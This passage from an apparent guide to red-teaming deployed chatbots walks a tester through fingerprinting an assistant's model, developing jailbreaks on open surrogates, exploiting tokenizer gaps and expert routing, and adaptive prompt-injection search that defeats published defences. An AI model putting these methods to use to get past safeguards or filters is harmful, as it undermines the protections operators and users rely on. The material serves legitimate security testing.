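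Some interfaces used to let customers raise or lower the score of any token, and in 2024 researchers showed that customers could use this setting to reconstruct the scores for the whole vocabulary. A full set of scores nearly identifies the model, because the last layer computes them all from a much shorter list of numbers, which leaves a pattern specific to the model's weights. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted the setting. By March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while four of the 11 providers in Cai and colleagues' survey, including Anthropic, returned none. A customer using the shop's chat window doesn't see any probabilities either.

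A provider that wants to prove what it runs can use secure hardware to certify the software and weights it has loaded. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. The provider has to set this up, so a tester can only ask for it.

### Instructions, filters and light fine-tuning

| Check | Hidden instructions | Output filter | Light fine-tuning |
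|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the name | Can dictate the answer | Can replace the answer | Can teach the model a wrong name |
| LLMmap | Have little effect, so a match reveals nothing about them | Can remove the responses that the tool relies on | Often passes for the original model |
| Equality tests | Can set off an alarm, but the tester can't tell that they caused it | Same problem | Often sets off an alarm, again with no sign of the cause |
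| Token probabilities | Change the values, so the reference needs the same instructions | Leaves no trace in the model's own values | Shows as a difference, but not what the training taught |

The hidden instructions matter most here, because they can change an assistant's behaviour as much as a different model would. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. One said that "knowing the prompt is in some sense like knowing the model weights". He had written the system prompt for his own test set-up, so he could tell whether an attack had got past it. The comparison isn't exact, since a tester can't compute anything from the prompt alone. But it's a useful warning to testers who think they know the target once they have confirmed the model's name.

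### How much one check should change the tester's mind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's tester is 70% sure the assistant runs on the named model. A fingerprint check then gives a result that is ten times more likely if the name is right than if it is wrong. Using Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the odds by ten, from 70:30 to 700:30, which raises the probability to 700/730, or about 96%.

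A ratio of ten is realistic for a good check on a model that nobody has fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a substitute. LLMmap accepted the genuine ones 97% of the time and the substitutes 5% of the time, a ratio of about 19. Model equality testing accepted them 95% and 19% of the time, a ratio of about 5. The shop's fine-tuning would lower the ratio. If a match were only twice as likely when the model's name was right as when it was wrong, the tester's confidence would rise only from 70% to 82%.

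Repeating the same check doesn't justify multiplying the odds by ten again, because whatever misled the first run, such as a close relative of the named model, will probably mislead the second. The factor also depends on which alternative the named model is compared with. A result that clearly separates two families may hardly separate two versions of one family, so it makes sense to keep separate odds for the family and the version. The tester should choose where to search based only on the level they have confirmed.

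### Repeating the check during the test

A match on one day doesn't show which model will be answering a few days later. Several people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had seen attacks stop working from one week to the next as developers updated their models. A sensible routine is to run a full check before the first test input and after the last, and a short check at the start of each day and whenever results change unexpectedly.

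For the short check, the tester saves a sample of responses on the first day and compares later samples with it. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect changes over time. In another invented case, the tester asks the shop's assistant which of four gift-wrap colours it recommends, 50 times on Monday and 50 times on Thursday. It recommends blue 31 times on Monday and 12 times on Thursday. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 8,000 comparisons. Signs of drift can also include a new wording for refusals, longer responses, or a sudden run of failures for an attack that used to work.

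Daily checks produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is 64%. A 1% threshold reduces that to 18%. The tester can also confirm any alarm with a fresh sample before acting on it. It also helps to avoid questions that depend on the shop's help pages, because editing a page will change the responses even if the model stays the same.

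The check questions should resemble the test inputs and be mixed in with them. If the shop sends refund requests to one model and small talk to another, a question about gift wrap may identify a model that never handles refunds. When testers confirm a change, they should record the date and treat the results before and after it as belonging to two different targets.

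## Using knowledge of the model to narrow the search

Once the shop's tester is fairly sure which model the assistant runs on, they can drop the inputs that can't work on that model and try the most promising ones first. Dropping inputs is safe as long as the facts about the model are right. Reordering them relies on a guess about which are most likely to work, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much the tester could gain or lose by guessing.

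### What a hint saves and what it can cost

In an invented example, the tester has 200 candidate inputs, each meant to get the assistant to promise a refund that the policy rules out. Ten of them work, but the tester doesn't know which. For simplicity, assume each candidate works either every time or never.

If the tester goes through the list in random order, the ten working candidates split the other 190 into eleven groups: those before the first working candidate, those between the first and the second, and so on. The groups are equally large on average, so about 17 failures come before the first success. The expected number of tries, including the success, is 201/11, or about 18. In general, with N candidates of which K work, the expected number of tries is (N + 1)/(K + 1).

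Now suppose that the model type points to 40 of the 200 candidates, and that 8 of the 10 working ones are among them. A tester who starts with those 40 needs 41/9 tries on average, or about 5. But if the 40 contain no working candidates, the tester tries all of them and then needs an average of 161/11, or about 15, more tries among the remaining 160, for a total of about 55.

So a wrong hint adds about 36 tries, while a right one saves only about 14. Starting with the shortlist reduces the average number of tries only if the tester is at least 73% sure of the hint. If the shortlist is no better than a random pick, the average stays at 18. The search takes longer when the shortlist leaves out everything that works, which can happen if the developer has fixed exactly the weaknesses that the tester has read about.

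To limit the extra tries a wrong hint would cause, the tester can alternate between the shortlist and the other candidates, starting with the shortlist. This takes about 8 tries if the hint is right and about 29 if it is wrong.

| Order of the search | Hint right | Hint wrong | Average if 70% sure | Average if 82% sure | Average if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
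| Shortlist first | 5 | 55 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Alternating | 8 | 29 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

Alternating is the best of the three for a tester who is between about 50% and 89% sure that the hint is correct. Confidence in the hint should usually be lower than confidence in the model's name, because a tester can be right about the name and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### What the tokenizer rules out

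Developers choose a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and people who fine-tune it normally keep the same tokenizer. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run the tokenizer locally and see how it splits any candidate without using up a query.

Three types of tokenizer are common. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pairs into longer pieces. WordPiece works similarly but chooses merges by how strongly two pieces are associated, not just by how often they occur together. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and trims it. A tester who knows the model family can usually tell which type it uses. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 2 and Baichuan under BPE, BERT and DistilBERT under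 WordPiece, and ALBERT and mBART under Unigram.

Knowing the model's tokenizer matters most when the filter in front of the model splits text differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes altered words that a filter with a WordPiece tokenizer can't recognise, while the generator's BPE tokenizer keeps enough of each word for the generator to use. If the filter and the model share a tokenizer, the tester has less reason to expect such a gap and can give altered words lower priority. But the tester can't identify the filter's tokenizer from the model's name. The filter may be a different model from a different company, and the operator rarely says which.

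Disguising words can also make a prompt easier to detect. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that BPE tokenizers split disguised text into many more and shorter tokens than ordinary text, and proposes that operators detect it by the average number of characters per token. A tester can calculate the same figure for each candidate in advance. If the candidates with unusually short tokens all fail in the same way, a filter of this kind may be the reason, so the failures are little evidence about the model itself.

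The shop's tester can put disguised words near the bottom of the list. The only filter they know of checks the assistant's responses, not the customer's messages, and a refund request contains no words that need hiding.

### Input types and context length

A model that accepts only text can't fail on an image, so the tester can drop every candidate attack that uses one. But a model may accept images while the shop's chat window has no upload button, so the documentation shows only an upper limit on what the system accepts.

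If customers can upload images, the tester should test image uploads early. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs slightly so that a model would describe a different scene of their choosing. They developed the changes on three open image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of attempts across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4. An older method using the same encoders averaged 36.2%, so the way the attack used them mattered a great deal.

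None of this required knowing which model was behind the interface. For the shop, it would therefore be more useful to know that customers can send photographs of damaged goods than to know the model's family. An altered photograph of an intact lamp might lead the assistant to describe the lamp as broken and offer a refund.

Context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. It has to cover the hidden instructions, any retrieved passages and the whole conversation. If the limit is 32,000 tokens, a candidate that needs a 40,000-token conversation won't fit, so the tester can drop or shorten it. A short limit can also raise the priority of other candidates. Some software makes room by cutting the oldest text, so it is worth checking whether the assistant still follows the refund policy late in a very long conversation. The operator may have set a lower limit than the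 model's own, and the tester may only notice this when earlier text no longer affects the assistant's replies.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but it also means that an unusual input may reach experts that safety training affected less.

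In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can exploit this by changing only the input. They first recorded which experts an open model used when it refused harmful requests, when it complied with them, and when it answered ordinary questions. They then used a program to search for added text that shifted the routing away from the experts used in refusals, and afterwards for text that also made a harmful response more likely.

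In one experiment on an open Qwen model, researchers switched experts off directly, and the result depended on how they chose which ones. With the experts most active on harmful requests switched off, the model still refused 92% of the time. When the researchers also used the other two kinds of recording to choose experts, refusals fell to 12%. An attacker who had learned only that the model has experts could not have made that selection.

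By changing only the input, the method raised the success rate on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to 24% on one set of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the best existing attack. On Qwen3 it reached only 2%, no better than an existing attack. Knowing that the target is a mixture-of-experts model therefore helps a tester only when a related open model is available, and even then the gain varies a lot between models.

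### The layout of the whole system

The layout of the surrounding system can guide the search better than the layout of the model. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for images that make a system of several chained models waste as much computing as possible. In their traffic-monitoring example, the first model finds people and cars. It sends images of people to a face recogniser, which needs about 10 billion calculations per person, and images of cars to a number-plate reader, which needs about 332 billion per car.

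From those two numbers alone, an attacker would expect false cars to require about 32 times as much computing as false people. The experiment came close to that ratio. Images that produced false cars multiplied the computing needed by 1,254, and images that produced false people multiplied it by 41, with the same inputs and the same limit on how much each image could change.

The shop's assistant also has a layout that a tester can use without knowing the model's name. It can search the help pages and look up orders, so a tester worried about running costs could start with messages that trigger many lookups at once. A tester worried about refunds could start with questions on which two help pages disagree, because the assistant may pick the more generous answer.

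### Why published weaknesses go out of date

The easiest way to get candidate attacks is to reuse ones that other people have already found. For a well-known model family, a tester can find collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. How long these collections stay useful depends mostly on whether the model is open-weight.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., 2026) repeated an earlier study that had prompted six models for hateful text about 34 groups of people. The repeat used each prompt alone and inside two known jailbreaks, and collected 1,836 responses per model. GPT-4's hateful responses fell from 312 in the original study to 0 in the repeat, and GPT-3.5's fell from 1,079 to 455. One jailbreak had stopped working on GPT-3.5, and both had stopped working on GPT-4, so a tester who tried them first on GPT-4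 would have used up those attempts without success.

The four older open models stayed weak, and their counts of hateful responses even rose, for example from 703 to 874 for Vicuna and from 310 to 742 for OPT. Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original study, so the models can't have got worse. Part of the rise probably comes from the labelling. People labelled the responses in the original study, while the repeat used a language model. That model labelled 748 of the original harmless responses hateful and only 270 of the hateful ones harmless. This would raise the counts, which makes the drop for the two GPT models more convincing.

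A published weakness of an open-weight model therefore lasts as long as somebody runs those weights. For a closed model, the tester should check the report's date and the exact version tested, and consider putting older reports in the bottom half of the list. Knowing only the developer isn't enough either. In the same experiment, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful responses, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 produced 1,253, the most of any model tested.

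The shop's tester can also run every published attack on the base model and keep the ones that still work, without sending any messages to the shop's system.

### Developing candidates on an open relative

That check is the simplest use of a surrogate. Testers can also use one to develop new candidates:

1. The tester picks an open model that is as close to the target as possible, and adds an imitation of the instructions and tools around the target.
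2. They write or generate many candidates and run each one on the surrogate several times. With the weights, they can also use gradient search.
3. They keep the candidates that work most reliably.
4. They send only those to the target.

The first three steps use computing time but no queries. The fourth relies on transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines when this happens. The researchers applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and each model responded to every input ten times. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

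Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores the strength of a jailbreak. A jailbreak succeeds on the target if at least one of the ten responses scores 0.5 or higher. A strong jailbreak therefore works nearly every time on the surrogate, but a jailbreak can count as a success on the target even if only one response in ten reaches 0.5.

They also measured how similarly two models represent prompts internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity is the number of these neighbours that the models share, divided by the number that appear in either model's set. If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

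Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, both measures helped predict transfer. The stronger a jailbreak was on the first model, the more likely it was to work on the second, and this link was more reliable when the two models were more similar. No pair with high similarity had poor transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had good transfer, so a surrogate unlike the target can still be useful. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion weights.

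The finding about strength is easier for a tester to use than the one about similarity, because measuring similarity requires the activations of both models, and nobody outside the company has those for a closed target. To estimate strength, a tester can run each candidate ten times on a surrogate and rank the candidates by their average score, instead of keeping everything that worked once.

### Making a surrogate more like the target

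If no close relative is available, a tester can try to make one. Angell and colleagues trained three surrogates to imitate targets from other families, without asking the targets any harmful questions. They used the targets' responses to 52,000 harmless instructions and added 5,120 refusals that the surrogate itself had written, so that it would keep its own safeguards.

Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. In the largest change, from Gemma-2 27B to Qwen-2.5 14B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained surrogates worked better on the targets than before, at every strength level the researchers tried. This was true for both the fixed collection and new attacks they developed on the surrogates by gradient search.

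Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The experiment supports this but doesn't settle it, because training on another model's responses changes many things besides similarity, such as style and length. The researchers also note that the rise in transfer didn't exactly follow the rise in similarity.

The method also has practical limits. Few testers can send 52,000 queries, although the early levelling-off suggests fewer might be enough. A support assistant may also not answer thousands of general questions. The method had almost no effect between two Llama models, which were already closely related. The shop's tester has the assistant's own base model, so imitation training would probably add little.

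The kind of surrogate may matter as much as its similarity to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary image classifiers with versions hardened by adversarial training, which means training on altered images so that the model learns to resist them. Altered images made with hardened surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target. They reduced the accuracy of hardened targets to 13% on average, compared with 48% for images from ordinary surrogates, and that of ordinary targets to 27%, compared with 33%. The experiment didn't include language models, so for a chatbot it is a reason to add a well-defended open model to the set of surrogates, but not to depend on one.

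### What a fine-tuned product inherits

The shop fine-tuned its copy of the model, so its tester needs to know how many of the base model's weaknesses remain. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *One Leak Away*, assuming an attacker who has the published base model and knows that the target comes from it, but has no access to the target and knows nothing about the fine-tuning data.

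One study used gradient search to write jailbreaks on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks written on a version's own base model worked significantly better than those written on unrelated base models. A simple classifier could also predict from the base model's activations which jailbreaks would carry over to the fine-tuned versions. These results suggest that fine-tuning for a narrow task leaves much of the base model's weakness in place.

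Tan and colleagues also point out that such an attacker can fine-tune the base model on unrelated data to make practice targets. The shop's tester could do this with public customer-service conversations. A candidate that still works after three different rounds of fine-tuning is more likely to work on the real target than one that works only on the original model.

In their work on mixture-of-experts models, Fei and colleagues tried their attacks on fine-tuned versions of six open models. They also tried them on six commercial services, mostly using a surrogate from the same developer or family. This allows a comparison between relatives with the same base model and more distant ones. The table shows their average results on one set of harmful requests.

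| Attack | Fine-tuned versions of the surrogate | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8% | 2% |
| General gradient search | 29% | 0% |
| Misrouter | 38% | 4% |
| An existing attack in ordinary sentences | 47% | 35% |
| Misrouter combined with that attack | 69% | 42% |

The gradient attacks lost nearly all their effect on the commercial services. How closely the models are related doesn't explain all of the difference between the two columns, because the targets also differed in other ways. The fine-tuned versions were already easier to attack, as the direct requests show, and the services may have had filters and hidden instructions. Still, the attack in ordinary sentences lost much less of its effect, which suggests that gradient search finds text that fits one model's weights too closely to work on other models.

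The averages also hide large differences between models. On the commercial services, the attack written in ordinary sentences worked more than 90% of the time on two models, from Mistral and DeepSeek, and at most 2% of the time on three others. None of the six commercial models is among the strongest of late 2026. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-4o mini, one of the six, so it is only an assumption that this model has experts to exploit.

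The shop's tester can therefore reasonably include text from gradient search among the candidates, because the assistant and the surrogate share a base model. A tester who faces a closed model and has only a distantly related model to work with should use the budget on candidates in ordinary language.

### What gets lost between the surrogate and the target

Attacks tend to transfer between models, but no particular attack is guaranteed to. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) make this point in *Contract And Conquer*, then describe a transfer attack that does come with a guarantee. Their program trains a small surrogate to copy the target's answers on images close to a given one, attacks the surrogate, and tests the result on the target. If the attack fails on the target, the program adds the failure to the training data, narrows the search and tries again.

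The attack provably succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate can match the target's answers on all the training examples with some confidence. That condition is plausible for an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. A chatbot can respond in countless ways, and no comparable proof covers it. Even for image classifiers, the guarantee requires repeated queries to the target, so the surrogate alone isn't enough.

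An attack that transfers is also usually weaker than a direct one. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, attackers with full access to the chained models multiplied the computing needed by up to 2,407. Attackers who knew the layout but had to develop their images on surrogates reached 58. That would still be a serious problem for the operator, but a tester who reported 58 as the worst case would have been wrong by a factor of about 40. (Most of these systems used untrained models, so the exact figures may not hold for real products.)

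It is also easy to assume that a result from one model version or endpoint applies to other versions in the same family. Nie and colleagues warn against this, but a reader could easily make the mistake with their own paper. The main results list "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1", which were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, according to the appendix. The attack worked on 80.9% of attempts on that preview, which doesn't establish how well it would work on the larger Gemini 3.1 models.

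The same caution applies to the shop. A jailbreak that works on the downloaded base model shows a weakness only in that model until it also works on the shop's assistant.

### The search plan for the support assistant

The shop's tester can start by building an imitation of the assistant from the base model, the shop's public help pages and a set of invented instructions that include the refund policy. They run each of the 200 candidates on it ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs, without sending any queries to the shop. The 40 with the highest average scores become the shortlist. If several are rewordings of one idea, the tester should keep the best two or three and replace the rest with different candidates, because a single fix by the shop would defeat all the rewordings.

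The tester can't be sure how far to trust this shortlist, because almost all the research on transfer concerns harmful requests, which the base model has learned to refuse. The base model never learned the shop's refund policy, so whether the assistant follows it depends mainly on the hidden instructions and the fine-tuning, both of which the tester has had to guess. General weaknesses, such as giving in after a customer repeats a demand five times, seem more likely to carry over than weaknesses specific to the policy's details.

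Fine-tuning may also have created weaknesses that the base model doesn't have. If the shop trained the assistant on old support chats in which staff sometimes granted refunds outside the policy to calm angry customers, the assistant may have learned to do the same. A surrogate would reveal this only if the tester happened to train it on similar chats.

For these reasons, the tester shouldn't be more than about 80% sure of the shortlist, and alternating is the better plan. The tester can also change their mind before trying all 40 shortlisted candidates. If the hint is right and 8 of the 40 work, there is about an 8% chance that the first ten tried will all fail. A tester who began 82% sure should be only about 26% sure after ten such failures, and could then give most of the remaining queries to the other 160 candidates.

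## Searching by trial when responses vary

The shop's assistant draws its words at random, so the same message may get a refund promise on one try and polite refusals on the next four. The plan for testing it did not allow for this, because it treated each of the 200 candidate messages as working either every time or never. The tester has to search for failures and work out at the same time which results were luck.

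### The search loop

Black-box searches follow much the same loop whether a person or a program runs them:

1. The tester chooses a goal and writes down what would count as reaching it, such as a promise to refund an order that is more than 30 days old.
2. They propose an input, either from the candidate list or based on an earlier attempt.
3. They send it in a new conversation and save the whole response.
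4. They score the response by how close it came to the goal.
5. They revise the most promising input, or go back to the list for a different one.
6. They stop when they have reached the goal reliably enough for the report, or when the query budget for that goal runs out.

The tester should set the number of tries for each idea before the first query. Otherwise they may give a favourite idea ten extra tries and drop a dull one after two, and the results will depend on the tester's patience as well as on the assistant.

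The scoring step determines how much the tester learns from each query. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built a search program in which one language model writes new inputs after seeing how earlier ones did. They point out that a score recording only success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which makes the search essentially random. So they had a second model rate each response from 1 to 10, and they gave the first model both the rating and the response.

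The shop's tester can score responses by hand in a similar way. A stock apology might score 0, a refusal that explains the policy 1, an offer to ask a colleague 2, a conditional promise 3 and an outright promise 4. A new wording that regularly moves the assistant from 1 to 2 may be worth pursuing even if it hasn't yet produced a refund. The stock apology is the least useful response because it looks the same however close the model came to promising a refund.

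### Four ways to choose the next input

The simplest method is to skip the revising step and send every target the same list of prepared inputs, called a fixed test set. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so it suits comparing two versions of a product. But the tester learns nothing from the responses until the end, and a developer may already have trained the model on the same list.

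Human testers read the whole response and can follow up on oddities nobody had planned to look for. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of red-teaming methods, *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, that experts regularly come up with creative attacks. Crowds of paid volunteers do less well, because many fill in the same template with different words. Human testers are also expensive, which limits how many inputs they can try.

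An attacker model is a language model that rewrites inputs. It proposes an input, an evaluator scores the target's response, and the attacker uses the score to write the next version. Some researchers also train the attacker during the search, rewarding it for high scores. Nasr and colleagues did this with 32 separate sessions of five attempts each, or 160 attempts per test item. That is a lot for a chat window but very little compared with gradient search, which can need 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find 20 tokens of text. A tester would run a search of that size on a surrogate model.

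All of these methods can work with single messages, while multi-turn search treats a whole conversation as the input. Each message builds on the assistant's last response, usually starting with something harmless. Purpura and colleagues cite a study in which human panels were much better at this than the automated methods it tested, although several programs for multi-turn search have appeared since. Chance also affects multi-turn search more. If each message in a hypothetical five-message conversation has an 80% chance of going as planned, the whole conversation succeeds only 33% of the time, and every full attempt takes five queries.

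| Method | Feedback it uses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | None until the end | Writing or finding the list | Can't adjust to the target |
| Human testers | The whole response, read with judgement | Pay and time | Few tries |
| Attacker model | The response and a score after each attempt | Queries, computing and a good scoring method | Can learn to please the scorer |
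| Multi-turn search | Every response in the conversation | Several queries per attempt | Chance enters at every message |

Automated methods also take people time to set up. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that chooses attacks, runs them and writes up the results from a plain-language request. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, and say it reduces weeks of work to hours. The agent has more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering an input, which gives over 20,000 pairs. This makes a broad search easy, but it also produces many chance successes. If every pair had a 1% chance of success, running each once would give about 200 successes, even though no pair was better than the rest.

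### Adaptive tests against fixed ones

An adaptive test changes the attack to suit the target's defences. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, attacking each with whichever method seemed most promising. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Many of the tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as an email or a web page. One defence, Spotlighting, marks parts of the input so the model can tell trusted text from the rest. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a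 model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

The search was less successful against some of the other defences. PIGuard, a filter designed to recognise injected instructions, let through 71% of attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The search program got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details. A tester who already knows the model type therefore has good reason to ask the operator about the filters as well.

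These figures show that a low score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a determined attacker would do. They are less useful for predicting attacks on the shop, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their programs often received more feedback than a customer gets, such as a filter's confidence score or token probabilities. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

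Against one defence, Data Sentinel, the trained attacker began with simple inputs that failed every time. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly improved them until the attack succeeded. A tester who had stopped during the early failures would have judged Data Sentinel much stronger than it was. Against other defences, the attacker's scores rose gradually.

### People against programs

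Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in 100%.

The comparison is between one program and the combined submissions of many people, most of which failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0 and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 0.4%, or one success in 250. If every submission had that chance, a lone tester who sent 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

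The participants could also watch the target's reasoning and actions as it worked, and the website told them whether they had succeeded. The shop's tester sees only the assistant's replies.

When people choose their own inputs, the success rate per submission depends on them as well as on the target, so comparing these rates can be misleading. In the competition, a filter called PromptGuard should have made attacks harder, but for five of the six models in its challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people took part in the two challenges, or because participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of inputs that already worked, since the prizes rewarded short inputs, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

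Combining the two approaches is therefore sensible. A program can try rewordings overnight, and a person can then read the unusual responses and choose which ideas to develop. Purpura and colleagues describe such systems, in which people select the relevant attacks from a program's output.

### The effort needed against leading systems

With enough tries, a search will often find something, so the effort it took can be more informative than the success rate. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time rose from minutes for the earlier generation to several hours for the later one. The testers were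 looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works across requests.

If the first search took ten minutes, a 40-fold increase means the second took less than seven hours, which one expert could complete in a long working day. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

Protection against jailbreaks varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the same tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

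These figures concern the requests that developers guard most carefully. The UK institute notes that the strongest safeguards apply only to certain categories of malicious request. No developer trained the base model to protect the shop's refund policy, so the tester will probably need much less effort than these figures suggest, even if the model came from a careful company.

### How chance misleads the search

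Suppose one of the shop tester's candidates gets a refund promise 10% of the time and another gets one 20% of the time. If the tester, not knowing these rates, tries each candidate five times, the better one comes out ahead only 49% of the time. They tie 34% of the time, often because neither works, and the worse one wins 17% of the time.

To tell them apart reliably, the tester needs many more tries. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that does. For this pair of candidates, the number of tries for each is roughly

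(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two products in the middle measure how much each candidate's results vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared difference between the success rates. The tester would need about 200 tries per candidate, or 400 queries in total, for this one comparison.

A search usually needs less certainty than this, because the tester only has to decide which candidate to work on next and can tolerate some wrong choices. Picking the candidate that did better, and tossing a coin after a tie, is right 66% of the time after five tries each and about 92% after 50.

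The problem gets worse as the tester compares more candidates, because the best result in a large group is usually partly luck. Suppose all 40 candidates on the shortlist have the same 10% success rate, and the tester tries each five times. There is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds two or more times, which looks like a rate of 40% or higher. The tester may then spend time refining a candidate that is no better than the others. An automated search has the same weakness if it tests each input once per round and keeps the highest scorer.

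Testers can also miss effective messages by chance. A message that works 20% of the time fails on its first try four times out of five, so a tester who drops messages after one refusal will discard most messages like it. It will also fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

A failure is also hard to explain. The model may have refused, the output filter may have replaced a promise, or an input that sometimes works may have failed by chance. The tester needs a new approach if the model refused, wording that the filter doesn't detect if the filter stepped in, and only another try if the failure was chance. Repeating the input helps to separate these causes. Refusals worded differently each time probably come from the model. If the same apology appears word for word, a filter is more likely, and the tester can check by asking an innocent question whose correct answer also mentions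 a refund.

### Spending the tries in stages

One remedy is to give every candidate a few tries, then use most of the remaining budget on those that showed some success. In another invented example, 10 of the 200 candidates work 20% of the time and the other 190 work 1% of the time. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind that the tester keeps under four plans.

| Plan | Queries | Strong candidates kept | Weak candidates kept |
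|---|---|---|---|
| Four tries each, keep any with a success | 800 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Four tries each, keep those with at least two | 800 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| One try each, then 20 more for any that worked, keep those with at least two successes in the 20 | about 280 | 1.9 | under 0.1 |
| Three tries each, then the same second stage | about 810 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

If each candidate gets four tries, the tester must choose between a list of mostly weak candidates and one that omits most of the strong ones. Splitting about the same number of queries into two stages yields 4.5 strong candidates and almost no weak ones. A single try per candidate, followed by a second stage, matches the stricter of the four-try plans using about a third of the queries. The second stage should count only the new tries, because a candidate may have passed the first stage by luck.

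The best split between breadth and depth depends on the goal. If the shop only wants to know whether the assistant can ever promise such a refund, the tester should favor breadth. Trying each of the 200 candidates once has a 98% chance of producing at least one promise, compared with 87% for trying one randomly chosen candidate 200 times. A promise from a weak candidate is still a failure that the tester should report to the shop. If the shop wants to know whether a customer could get refunds regularly, the tester needs depth, because the answer depends on how often the best candidates work.

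The earlier runs on the surrogate can decide which candidates go first, but they don't count as tries on the target.

Once a message works, the tester should change one thing at a time to learn why. Suppose a message succeeds after the tester has added an order number and made the tone more polite. Either change could be responsible, or neither. The tester can test the order number by alternating between messages with and without it, sending each 20 times, and then do the same for the tone. Alternating ensures that if the shop updates the assistant during the day, the update affects both versions equally. Before anything works, larger changes make more sense. The search program that Nasr and colleagues built keeps inputs of different lengths and styles so that it doesn't refine only one idea.

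Searching by trial requires full records. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to send the same input several times, because an attack may succeed only after repeated attempts, and to record every input, not just the successful ones. For manual tests, it suggests using a proxy, a program between the tester and the target that saves all the traffic. Each entry should include the exact response, the time and any earlier messages in the conversation. If a tester saves only the successes, the records will not show whether an input worked once in two tries or once in 50.

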